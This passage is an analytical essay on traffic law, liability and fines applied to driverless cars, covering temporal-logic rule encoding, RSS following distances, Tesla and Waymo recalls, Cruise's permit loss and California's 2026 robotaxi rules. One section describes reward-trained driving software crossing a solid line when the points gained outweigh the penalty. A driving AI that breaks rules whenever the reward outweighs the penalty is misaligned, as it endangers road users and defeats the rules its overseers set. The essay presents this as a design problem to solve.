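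Van Benthem concludes that the best limit was below 55 mph, though probably not far below, because driving slower than 55 saves little fuel and hardly reduces pollution. He could not calculate it exactly because he had data only on increases from 55 and had to infer the effects of lower limits. If he is right, Congress came close to the best limit while trying to solve a different problem, and the states then moved away from it. He suspects they were responding to voters who wanted to drive faster, particularly city dwellers who used rural freeways but didn't live near them.

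The right speed limit also depends on the cars on the road. Engines are much cleaner than they were in the 1980s, so raising the limit from 55 to 65 mph would now add little pollution, although raising it from 65 to 75 would still add a significant amount.

### What happened when drivers became harder to sue

Changes in liability for car accidents offer a similar natural experiment. A negligent driver traditionally had to pay for the injuries they caused, usually through an insurer. Under no-fault insurance, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the accident, and victims can sue only if their injuries pass a threshold, such as a set amount of medical bills. Massachusetts adopted the first American no-fault law in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975. If liability makes people drive more carefully, accidents should have increased in those states.

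The thresholds keep many people from suing, even though they are often only a few hundred dollars. *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents* (Hammitt and Rolph, 1985) estimated from insurance claims that modest thresholds halve the number of successful claimants and that the strictest may exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimates that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Nationwide, that would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year. States with stricter thresholds for suing had larger increases, as one would expect if weaker liability was the cause.

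Researchers disagree about whether no-fault insurance laws increase fatal accidents. David Loughran, an economist at RAND, studied accidents between 1967 and 1989 and found no evidence that the no-fault laws of the early 1970s increased fatal accident rates. He also found no link between no-fault insurance and the overall accident rate or how often drivers were negligent. In the 1980s, one study found that no-fault laws increased deaths, and another repeated the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, which covers all states from 1982 to 1994, found higher fatal accident rates under no-fault. Its analysis allows for the possibility that states with particular accident problems were more likely to adopt no-fault.

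Part of the difference comes from what the studies compare. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, so comparing accidents before and after adoption measures the combined effect of both laws. Cohen and Dehejia tried to separate the effects by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. When they used all the states instead, the estimated effect of no-fault was smaller but still statistically significant.

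The results also depend on the period studied. Loughran concentrated on the years around the original laws. When Cohen and Dehejia restricted their own analysis to a four-year window around each law, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant, so the two studies' findings for those years are fairly similar. The smaller sample may explain the change. The early 1970s were also an unusually bad time for such a test, because the oil crisis and the 55 mph limit came while states were adopting no-fault laws and probably affected rural states differently from urban ones. Studies that include later decades are less affected by these events, but they allow more time for other differences between the states to develop.

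Cohen and Dehejia also tested whether insurance makes people careless, which economists call moral hazard. They estimate that each one-point fall in the percentage of uninsured motorists increases deaths by 2%. This result seems fragile, because compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured motorists by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%, but had no clear effect on deaths. By their estimate, deaths should have risen by nearly 5%. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, and that this hid the effect on everyone else. That is possible, and *On the Road Again* offers some support for moral hazard. It found higher fatality rates between 1982 and 2006 in states that raised the minimum amount of insurance drivers had to buy.

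Weakening liability seems to have made driving somewhat more dangerous, by a few percent at most, and the true effect may be close to zero. The 35% and 44% figures for speed limits apply only to the roads where the limit changed, while no-fault laws cover every road in a state, so comparing these effects does not show that rules are ten times as powerful as liability. No-fault also leaves much liability in place. It mainly blocks lawsuits over relatively minor injuries, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, so a driver who kills someone can usually still be sued.

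A simpler reason to expect a small effect is that drivers already have a strong motive to avoid crashes, because they might die in one. Insurance also pays most claims, so even under the old system a careless driver mostly risked a higher premium.

### Harm from exhaust

Neither fear of crashing nor liability for accidents makes drivers care about their exhaust. Van Benthem's birth records illustrate how hard the resulting harm can be to detect. After California raised its speed limits in 1987, carbon monoxide and other pollutants increased near the affected freeways, and the probability of a fetal death in the third trimester rose by about 9%. That amounts to 4 to 36 additional deaths a year, depending on how far from the road he assumed the pollution spread.

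The effect is visible only in the records of hundreds of thousands of pregnancies, so no family could have known that it was affected. In Shavell's model, the chance of a lawsuit was therefore zero.

Idling engines cause the same kind of harm on a smaller scale, and they also make noise. Many cities ban idling, but the bans are hard to enforce. An officer has to watch a truck long enough to prove the offence, which takes time from more urgent work, and a driver who notices the officer can switch off the engine.

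New York City pays the public to help enforce its idling limit, which is three minutes, or one minute next to a school. Anyone can film a truck or bus that idles for longer and send the video to the city's Department of Environmental Protection. If the city collects a fine, the person who filmed the vehicle gets a quarter of it. Fines start at $350, so a successful report earns at least $87.50. By 2023 people were sending in tens of thousands of complaints a year, and for some it had become something like a job.

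The rewards give people a reason to report idling, but they create other problems. A police officer who wants cleaner air can ask the driver to switch off the engine, but someone hoping for $87.50 would rather it kept running until the three minutes are up. People also look where trucks are easy to find, which may not be where the air is worst. The ban has exceptions, such as for an engine that powers a truck's loading equipment, and a video taken from the sidewalk may not show whether one applies. Truck owners complain of bounty hunting, and the people who film the trucks complain of threats from drivers.

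### The chance of being caught and the size of the fine

Suppose the police catch one illegally idling truck in a thousand and fine the driver $350. Each offence then costs the driver 35 cents on average, which is hardly enough to matter. If paid observers raise the chance of being caught to one in fifty, the average cost rises to $7. The city could reach the same average without observers by raising the fine to $7,000, and the two policies would be equivalent for a driver who cares only about the average cost.

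Drivers seem to respond more clearly to changes in the chance of being caught than to changes in the penalty. Norway raised its fixed penalties for speeding substantially between 1995 and 2004, but in 2007 Rune Elvik and Peter Christensen found no evidence that people sped less as a result. In 2003, Oregon laid off about a third of its highway troopers because of budget cuts. Gregory DeAngelo and Benjamin Hansen found that police then wrote far fewer tickets and that road deaths and injuries rose.

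Speed cameras catch almost every speeding driver at one spot, and the penalty is usually an ordinary fine. A 2010 Cochrane review by Cecilia Wilson and colleagues collected 35 studies of them, and every study that counted crashes found 8% to 49% fewer near the cameras afterwards. The true effects are probably toward the lower end. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and authorities tend to put cameras where there has recently been a run of bad crashes, which would often have ended anyway.

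Some states enforced their insurance laws by checking drivers' coverage after an accident, and some by requiring proof of insurance when a car was registered. Cohen and Dehejia found that proof at registration reduced the share of uninsured motorists by a further 1.7 percentage points, while checks after accidents made no clear difference, probably because drivers who don't expect an accident don't expect to be checked.

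### When the driver is software

Some of this evidence applies directly to driverless cars. A pedestrian hit at 40 mph is in the same danger whether a person or a computer was driving, and exhaust is just as harmful to people nearby. Evidence about how human drivers behave is harder to apply to driverless cars.

When the speed limit rose by 10 mph, human drivers sped up by only 3 or 4 mph, partly because many had already been exceeding the old limit and partly because some didn't want to go faster. If a company programmed its cars to drive at the limit, they would speed up by the full 10 mph. Human drivers' judgment therefore reduces the effect of a badly chosen limit, a protection that legislators may not have with software.

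The no-fault studies probably understate how much liability could matter for a robotaxi company. Human drivers who can't be sued still have a reason to avoid crashes, because they could be hurt themselves. A robotaxi has no driver, and the engineers who wrote its software aren't in the car. The company wants to keep its passengers safe because they are its customers, but pedestrians and people in other cars are not, and liability is one of the few things that make their injuries expensive for the company.

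Fines also work differently for autonomous cars. A driver may slow down for a few weeks after a ticket and then forget, so the police have to keep reminding people. Software doesn't lapse in this way, though someone should check it again after each update. The fine has to influence whoever decides how the cars behave, and that person can calculate whether breaking a rule is worth the fine, which most drivers don't do. For a company, then, the size of a fine should matter about as much as the chance of getting one. A small fine for every violation can become a routine expense, as Waymo's parking tickets may already be.

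If New York fined a company for idling one of its thousand driverless trucks, the company could stop all of them from idling by the next morning. It could instead program every truck to switch off just before the three-minute limit, wait a moment and start again.

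## Turning traffic rules into driving software

A human driver can wait until reaching a stop sign to work out what "stop" means. Engineers who program a driverless car have to specify it in advance, in more detail than the law does, and every car in the fleet will then act on their decision.

### From a sentence to a formula

Rule 171 of Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign, and to wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off. To turn this into software, engineers first have to define its terms using things the car can measure. "Behind the line" might mean that the front bumper hasn't reached the paint. "Stopped" might mean any speed below 0.1 metres per second, since sensors are never accurate enough to require exactly zero. The rule doesn't specify how long a stop must last, so engineers have to choose a duration. *Receding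 Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses one second.

Junction rules are among the easier traffic rules to turn into software. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translated several of them into code, notes that most other rules in the Highway Code describe how a good driver behaves rather than set out a clear duty.

The next step is to write the rule in a formal language. Engineers often use temporal logic, which adds words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to ordinary logic. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives simple examples such as "always stay in lane" and "eventually turn left". The stop rule becomes something like this, where the arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be":

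always [approaching a stop line → (behind the line) until (stopped for one second and the gap is safe)]

The most basic version of temporal logic can express the order of events but not how long they last, so it cannot specify a duration such as one second. For rules with durations, *TR2MTL* (2024) recommends two extended versions, metric and signal temporal logic. Signal temporal logic can also score how well a car keeps a rule. With a speed limit of 15 metres per second, a car whose top speed on a path is 13 scores 2, and one whose top speed is 16 scores −1. The software can then choose the possible path with the best scores.

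Even the word "until" has two possible meanings, and developers must choose one. In the strict sense, the gap must eventually come, so a car waiting for an endless stream of traffic to pass would break the rule. In the weaker sense, the car may wait indefinitely. The weaker sense is safer at a stop sign, but it also allows the car never to move again.

Language models can do some of this translation. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, applied them to 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words. Four translators built on language models produced formulas with the same meaning as one another for only a quarter of the sections, compared with 87% for a set of short instructions to robots. Saha and colleagues then had the models compare and revise their answers. To check 106 of the resulting formulas, they showed people one example of conduct that each formula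 prohibits and asked whether the law also prohibits it. People said it did in 89 cases. This test can catch formulas that are too strict, but not ones that are too lenient. The formulas also often omitted distances and speeds. Virginia's law on aggressive driving lists specific offences, such as following too closely, but its formula amounted to "never drive aggressively".

### When a car may break a rule

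Rules sometimes conflict, so engineers have to rank them. Veer and colleagues put avoiding a collision first, then not crossing a solid lane line, then not crossing a dashed one, with staying above 2 metres per second lower down. Each rule is worth slightly more than twice the points of the one below it. With three rules, worth about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0 points, a path that follows only the top rule scores higher than one that follows only the other two.

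In the simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle from behind. If it was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped. Otherwise, it crossed the dashed line into the next lane if there was room, or the solid line onto the shoulder if there wasn't.

Suppose a double-parked van blocks the lane on a street with a solid centre line. The car can stop safely, so under this ranking it stops and waits until the van leaves. Ranking the minimum speed above the solid line would be worse, because the car would cross the line whenever traffic ahead stopped.

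A better solution is to write an exception into the rule. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) explains that British drivers may cross a double white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe. Engineers can add this to the "if" part of the formula, so that the ban applies only when no stationary vehicle is blocking the lane. But a van waiting at a red light is also stationary, so the software has to distinguish it from a vehicle that drivers may pass, perhaps by checking for hazard lights or a traffic signal ahead. In tests for the same paper, a BMW's lane-change system failed to apply even the basic ban and would cross a double solid line on a country road.

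Liability can also influence the ranking. An example in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) splits the rule against collisions in two and ranks avoiding crashes that would be the car's fault above avoiding crashes that others cause. This ranking makes sense for a company worried about negligence claims, but it may be worse for a pedestrian who steps out without looking.

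### A formula for safe following distance

Negligence law requires drivers to take reasonable care, which is even harder to program than a safe gap. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a mathematical interpretation of this duty in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalizes five common-sense rules, including "do not cut in recklessly" and "do not hit someone from behind".

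To avoid hitting the car in front, a car has to leave enough room for a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car accelerates until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

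Suppose both cars are going 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies a software version of RSS, suggests a response time of 1 second for a driverless car, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The distance is then

13.9 + 1.75 + 37.8 − 12.1 ≈ 41 metres.

A common German rule of thumb, half the speed in metres, gives only 25. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the rear car might be accelerating, and other assumptions matter too:

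| Assumptions at 50 km/h | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Intel's suggested values | 41 m |
| The same, but the rear car doesn't accelerate | 26 m |
| The same as the first row, but the front car can brake at 12 m/s² | 45 m |
| The same as the first row, but the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 79 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule will never hit the car in front if the assumptions hold. They want regulators to help choose the assumed values, because extreme caution would bring traffic to a halt. If the rule assumed that the front car could brake infinitely hard, for example, the car behind would have to treat it as a wall. Under the model, a car that did not respond properly is responsible for the crash, which could help a court decide a negligence claim.

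The assumptions do not always hold. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a car's software cannot determine how good the brakes of the car in front are, and may not have accurate data on the state of its own. A distance that is safe on an icy hill would be much longer than necessary on a dry, flat road. They also found that the formula sometimes gives too short a distance. Suppose a car going 30 metres per second can brake at 9 m/s², and the car in front is going 20 and can brake at only 3. Ignoring response time, the rear car needs 50 metres to stop and the front car 67, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car must start more than 8 metres behind to avoid hitting the front car while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula to deal with such cases.

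The engineering association IEEE used RSS as one of the sources for a standard, IEEE 2846. Intel, which owned Mobileye, offered the model as a starting point, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. Weast, then at Intel, chaired the working group. But the standard, published in April 2022, adopted the idea of shared assumptions rather than the formula. It lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that developers must consider in certain situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake. The working group later published a separate guide to choosing the values. The standard does not cover errors in what the car perceives, and complying with it does not guarantee safety. The standard is therefore closer to a management requirement than to an operating rule, since a company could consider everything on the list and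 still program its cars to follow too closely.

### Learning from drivers or from results

Much of the software learns from data, so engineers don't write every driving decision by hand. Di and colleagues divide the training methods into those that control behaviour and those that control outcomes, the same distinction they apply to driving tasks.

Imitation is a behaviour-based method in which the software learns from recordings to do what human drivers did in each situation, so nobody has to write down how to merge. But it also learns their bad habits. If most of the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, the software will probably do so too, unless engineers remove those examples. Good drivers also provide few examples of how to recover from a mistake. When Waymo's researchers trained their ChauffeurNet system on 30 million examples of expert driving, they had to add artificial ones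 in which the car crashed or left the road.

Training by reward is based on outcomes. The software tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and earns points for results such as arriving quickly without a crash. Breaking a traffic rule effectively means losing points. If the software gains more points by arriving sooner than it loses by crossing a solid line, it will cross the line, just as a company might break a parking rule when the fine is small. Engineers can raise the penalty, perhaps by including the expected cost of lawsuits, or add a separate layer of control that enforces the rule absolutely.

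Companies can also combine the methods. In another Waymo study that Di and colleagues describe, researchers trained software to imitate human drivers and then added a simple penalty for unsafe driving. In the most difficult situations, this software failed over 38% less often than software trained by imitation alone. This suggests that imitation works well for ordinary driving but is not enough for dangers that drivers rarely meet.

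### Teslas that rolled through stop signs

Tesla deliberately departed from a traffic rule in a 2020 version of its Full Self-Driving software. A "rolling stop" feature let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The driver still had to supervise the car, so it wasn't an AI agent in the full sense, but the engineers faced the same question about what "stop" should mean.

According to Consumer Reports, the feature worked only in clear visibility, where every road into the intersection had a low speed limit and the car detected no other cars, pedestrians or bicycles. Tesla had, in effect, written its own exception to the stop rule without any legislature's approval. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), and disabled the feature with a software update.

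Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", Insurance Journal (2022) reported. A slow roll through an empty intersection rarely hurts anyone, but the exception's safety depended on how reliably the car could detect a cyclist, and a full stop gives the car and its driver more time to see one. If rolling stops are safe in some conditions, lawmakers can permit them, as Idaho has since 1982 by letting cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs.

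The software still broke traffic rules after Tesla removed the feature. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software, partly because, according to Fortune (2023), it did not always stop completely at intersections or follow speed limits.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, and stay stopped until the lights go off or the bus moves on. In temporal logic, this is another "until" rule. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too soon.

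NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus. On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The report also mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. This suggests that two sensible rules may have conflicted, one to wait for the bus and the other to get out of the way.

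Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 cases in one school year of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district complained that Waymo's software updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology. A company can send an update to every car at once, but may need several attempts to find one that works.

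On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed two recalls that also concerned rules of the road. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo filed one after its cars entered closed freeway lanes. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped while police directed traffic by hand.

Hand signals are particularly difficult to program because an officer can tell a driver to do something that is normally illegal, such as going through a red light. The software has to recognise who is an officer, understand the gesture and rank it above the traffic light. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020) proposed measuring how often a car fails to detect such directions, including those to break a traffic rule.

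### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. California law requires drivers to treat a dark signal as a stop sign. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this and later said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But many cars stopped and stayed put, blocking traffic and contributing to the long waits for emergency dispatchers that Conklin described. Waymo explained that its cars sometimes sent a request for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The company had adopted this precaution when its service was much smaller. During the power cut, so many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up.

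Suppose 20 employees each answer a request in 30 seconds, or 2,400 requests an hour in total. If 800 cars each meet one dark traffic signal a minute and ask for help at one in ten, they make 4,800 requests an hour. If the cars could keep driving while they waited, 2,400 requests would be unanswered after an hour. In practice, the waiting cars would block intersections, so a rule that is cautious for one car can be dangerous when a whole fleet follows it.

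Unlike Tesla's engineers, who had copied a common but illegal human habit, Waymo's had left out a habit that keeps traffic moving. A person at a dark intersection edges forward, watches the other drivers and goes when they seem to be waiting. Programming Waymo's cars to proceed if nobody answered their request for help within, say, 20 seconds would have been risky, because a car that asks for help may have misunderstood the situation. If the signal is working and the car simply can't see it, driving on could put it in front of fast cross traffic. Waymo instead said it would give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark signals more decisively.

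### Keeping up with speeding traffic

A harder question is whether driverless cars should exceed the speed limit when everyone else does. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, who led software development for Google's self-driving cars, told Reuters that the cars could go up to 10 mph over the limit because driving slower than surrounding traffic could be dangerous.

A car doing 65 mph among cars doing 75 forces other drivers to brake or change lanes, and some will tailgate it. Requiring a self-driving car never to exceed the limit is also arguably unfair, because it holds the car to a stricter rule than human drivers. Police usually tolerate a few miles per hour over the limit, and many American limits are based partly on how fast people already drive.

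The classic evidence comes from David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways, which found that cars going much slower or much faster than average crashed more often. However, some of the slow cars were probably slowing to turn, which is dangerous for other reasons. In 1997 Craig Kloeden and colleagues studied crashes in Adelaide, Australia, on roads with a limit of 60 km/h. They found that the risk of a crash that injured someone roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, but did not clearly increase for cars going slower than the limit. This result comes from city roads and may not hold on freeways, but it considerably weakens the safety argument for speeding.

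Speed also makes crashes deadlier, even when all the traffic speeds up together, as it did when American states raised their limits. Matching the flow becomes circular once many cars are automated, because if every car matches the others, nothing holds the speed down. By contrast, a few cars that keep to the limit on a two-lane road slow everyone behind them.

A company that programs its cars to speed also takes a legal risk. Code that allows 10 mph over the limit shows that someone chose to allow speeding, so the company can't say it didn't notice, as a human driver can. After a crash, the victim's lawyer would certainly ask why the company made that choice.

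An exception to the speed limit is probably most justified when it is brief, such as when a car has to merge into fast traffic from a short ramp. Lawmakers could permit that and specify how fast a car may go and for how long. If they think all traffic on a road can safely go faster, they can raise the limit for human drivers too.

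## California's robotaxi tickets and permits

California's traffic laws apply to driverless cars, but until July 2026 the police had no way to ticket one for an illegal turn. The state relied on permits instead, and the DMV's only formal powers over a permit were to suspend or revoke it. The regulations the state approved on April 28, 2026 added a kind of traffic ticket and milder restrictions on permits.

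### Three stages and two agencies

To run a robotaxi service, a company has to test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply for a deployment permit, which lets the public use them. In each test stage, light vehicles now have to cover 50,000 miles and heavy trucks 500,000, according to the California DMV. The company also has to prepare a safety case that covers its hardware, software and operations.

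A well-funded company can easily reach fifty thousand miles, since 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would do it in ten days. The requirement is also a weak test of safety. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so a driving system that crashed five times as often would still have about a 60% chance of finishing a stage without a crash. The requirement can stop a system that fails every few days, but the DMV has to judge subtler problems from the safety case.

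The DMV decides whether a company's cars can drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company can charge passengers. The company's application to the DMV must define where and in what conditions its cars can drive. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The Commission then checks that the company has insurance and the DMV's permit, and reviews its plan for keeping passengers safe. The plan covers, for example, how a blind passenger finds the right car and what the company does if a hostile stranger approaches the car.

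Some problems can end up handled by neither agency. In January 2026 Waymo asked the Commission to approve its expansion to more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys, and pointed to the power cut in San Francisco the month before. It also wanted cities to have a say in where robotaxis operate. Staff approved the expansion in August, replying in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that road safety was the DMV's job and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking.

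But the DMV had approved the same expansion on November 21, 2025, a month before the power cut. The Commission's staff did ask Waymo how it would protect riders during such disruptions. It seems the service could start without anyone having to decide whether San Diego's trolleys were at risk, although the DMV can still restrict the permit if they are.

### How Cruise lost its permits

By June 2026 the DMV had suspended or revoked the permits of just two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It acted against Pony.ai after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021. The other company was Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned.

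In August 2023 the Commission let Cruise run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV apparently thought suspending the permit was too severe because it would have closed the whole service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

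Cruise showed the DMV a video of the crash. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate later reported that internet problems had probably kept regulators from seeing the whole video clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

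Cruise was later fined for the concealment, not for the crash itself. It paid $112,500 to the Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report. These payments totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in late 2024.

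Losing the permits surely hurt Cruise more than the fines did, but it may not have been the only reason the company closed. General Motors said that expanding a robotaxi business would take too much time and money in a competitive market. Still, Cruise might have competed better if it had kept carrying passengers in San Francisco that year.

A penalty this severe can discourage disclosure. The DMV relied on Cruise's own recording to find out what had happened, and a company that could lose its whole business over a video has a strong reason not to draw attention to the worst part. If the likely result of full disclosure had been a smaller fleet for a few months, Cruise's staff might have been more forthcoming.

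### Milder penalties and more reports

The 2026 regulations let the DMV order restrictions that it had to negotiate in 2023. It can limit how many cars a company runs, how fast they go, and when, where, on what types of road and in what weather they drive. It can also require a person to be in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem.

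The regulations also add operating rules for emergencies. A company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and obey electronic orders to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire. It has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The limit applies only to giving that instruction, so a car in heavy traffic could take much longer to get out. A stalled car may not be able to leave at all, as firefighters found on Powell Street. For those cases, companies must explain to emergency crews how to immobilise or move a car by hand.

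The DMV also now requires companies to report crashes and total miles at every stage. Companies used to report crashes to the DMV only during testing, so they could tell it less once they started carrying the public, though they still had to report crashes to the federal government. They must now also report what the DMV calls immobilisations, where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it. Each immobilisation report must include how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

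With these figures, the DMV could calculate how often each company's cars block emergency crews per million miles, which San Francisco could not do in 2023. But the definition of "immobilised" leaves out many stops. According to the California State Assembly, the Waymo cars that stopped during the 2025 power cut eventually finished their trips. If nobody had to drive them away, they seem not to count as immobilised, even if they blocked an intersection for ten minutes.

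### A traffic ticket without a fine

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, could not issue a citation for a Waymo car's alleged illegal U-turn because the car had no driver, so they contacted the company, according to Claycord's *Self-Driving Cars Could Receive Notices Of Traffic Violations Under New Law*.

The legislature had already addressed this problem in Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024, but the law did not take effect until July 1, 2026. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer of the driving system. The officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration papers, give it to a company representative at the scene, or send it to the company. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer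 marks it for priority review because the car seemed likely to injure someone. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

The traffic violation itself carries no set penalty. The DMV can ask for the car's video and data on its speed, braking and steering, and can then restrict the permit if it finds a danger. *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Phil Ting, presents the notices mainly as a source of data that can reveal repeated problems. A separate California law of September 2026 includes fines, but only for obstructing emergency crews.

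In comments on the draft regulations, SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, pointed out that notices replace the fines and points that human drivers receive. California can suspend the licence of a driver who collects four points in a year, and an ordinary moving violation usually adds one. This limit would not work for a fleet, because a company with 1,200 cars would collect 120 points a year even if each car committed only one violation every ten years. The DMV now receives figures for both violations and miles driven, so it could compare them, but the regulations set no violation rate at which it has to act.

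The notices also depend on the company's honesty, because the police do not have to send the DMV a copy. According to the Assembly's background paper, it is unclear how an officer could check that a notice had arrived. A company would be foolish to throw one away, since the officer may remember it and the company's permit would be at stake. But the Cruise case is a good reason not to rely on a company alone to pass on evidence against itself, and having police send a copy would take little effort.

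There seems to be no public count of the notices police have issued since July. Publicity could be one of the main effects of a ticket with no fine. Koopman's argument that keeping count of citations may motivate a company is strongest if customers, journalists and city councils can see the count.

### Is a parking fine a price?

Unlike notices of noncompliance, parking tickets carry fines, don't involve the DMV, and have totals that anyone can obtain. They also give a rough test of whether small fines change what a fleet does.

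A fine works as a price if a company pays it whenever breaking the rule is worth more than the fine. Waymo's rising number of tickets in San Francisco suggests that it treats fines this way, but its fleet has also grown a lot. The figures below come from Gazetteer SF, except for the weekly rates, which are calculated from them.

| Period | Tickets in San Francisco | Tickets per week | Waymo cars in the Bay Area |
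|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 | Not available |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 | Over 800 in August |
| January 1 to July 19, 2026 | 4,131 | 145 | Over 1,200 in September |

Between 2025 and 2026, tickets per week rose by about 80% and the fleet grew by about 50%, so tickets per car rose by about a fifth. This estimate is crude because the fleet serves the whole Bay Area, while the tickets come only from San Francisco. Each car may also have been making more trips, and city officials may have been watching the cars more closely. Fleet growth still seems to explain most of the increase in tickets, and there is no sign that the fines made each car park more carefully.

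That isn't surprising, because the fines are small. Waymo owed $957,008 for about eighteen and a half months, or about $1.70 per car per day with an average of 1,000 cars. If each car made 20 trips a day, the fines would add less than 9 cents to the cost of a trip.

Waymo pays its tickets through a city programme for fleets. A spokesperson said the company was working to improve how its cars park (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*).

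Some of these stops may be worth allowing. Passengers have to get out somewhere, and a car that circles the block looking for a legal space adds to traffic. The most common violation, with 2,038 tickets, was using spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Letting someone out in an empty tour-bus space for 30 seconds does almost no harm, but blocking a bike lane can force a cyclist into fast traffic, and a fine of around $100 may be far too low for that. If fines matched the harm, a company that treated them as prices would make roughly the right decisions. But San Francisco didn't set its fines to match the harm, and officers see only some of the stops.

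Waymo got 577 of its tickets, about one a day, on one stretch of North Point Street near the tourist attractions at Pier 39. A human taxi driver might not know that other drivers keep getting tickets there, but Waymo does, and it could tell every car to avoid the spot. Either the fines were too small to be worth the trouble, or there was nowhere legal nearby for passengers to get out.

The city could find out by marking a legal loading zone on the street. If the tickets continued, the city could raise the fine each time a company broke the same rule at the same address. A company whose cars share information can reasonably be expected to learn from the first few tickets, and an escalating fine would give it a reason to. The fine for a stop that the company could not have foreseen would still be about $100.

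### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones

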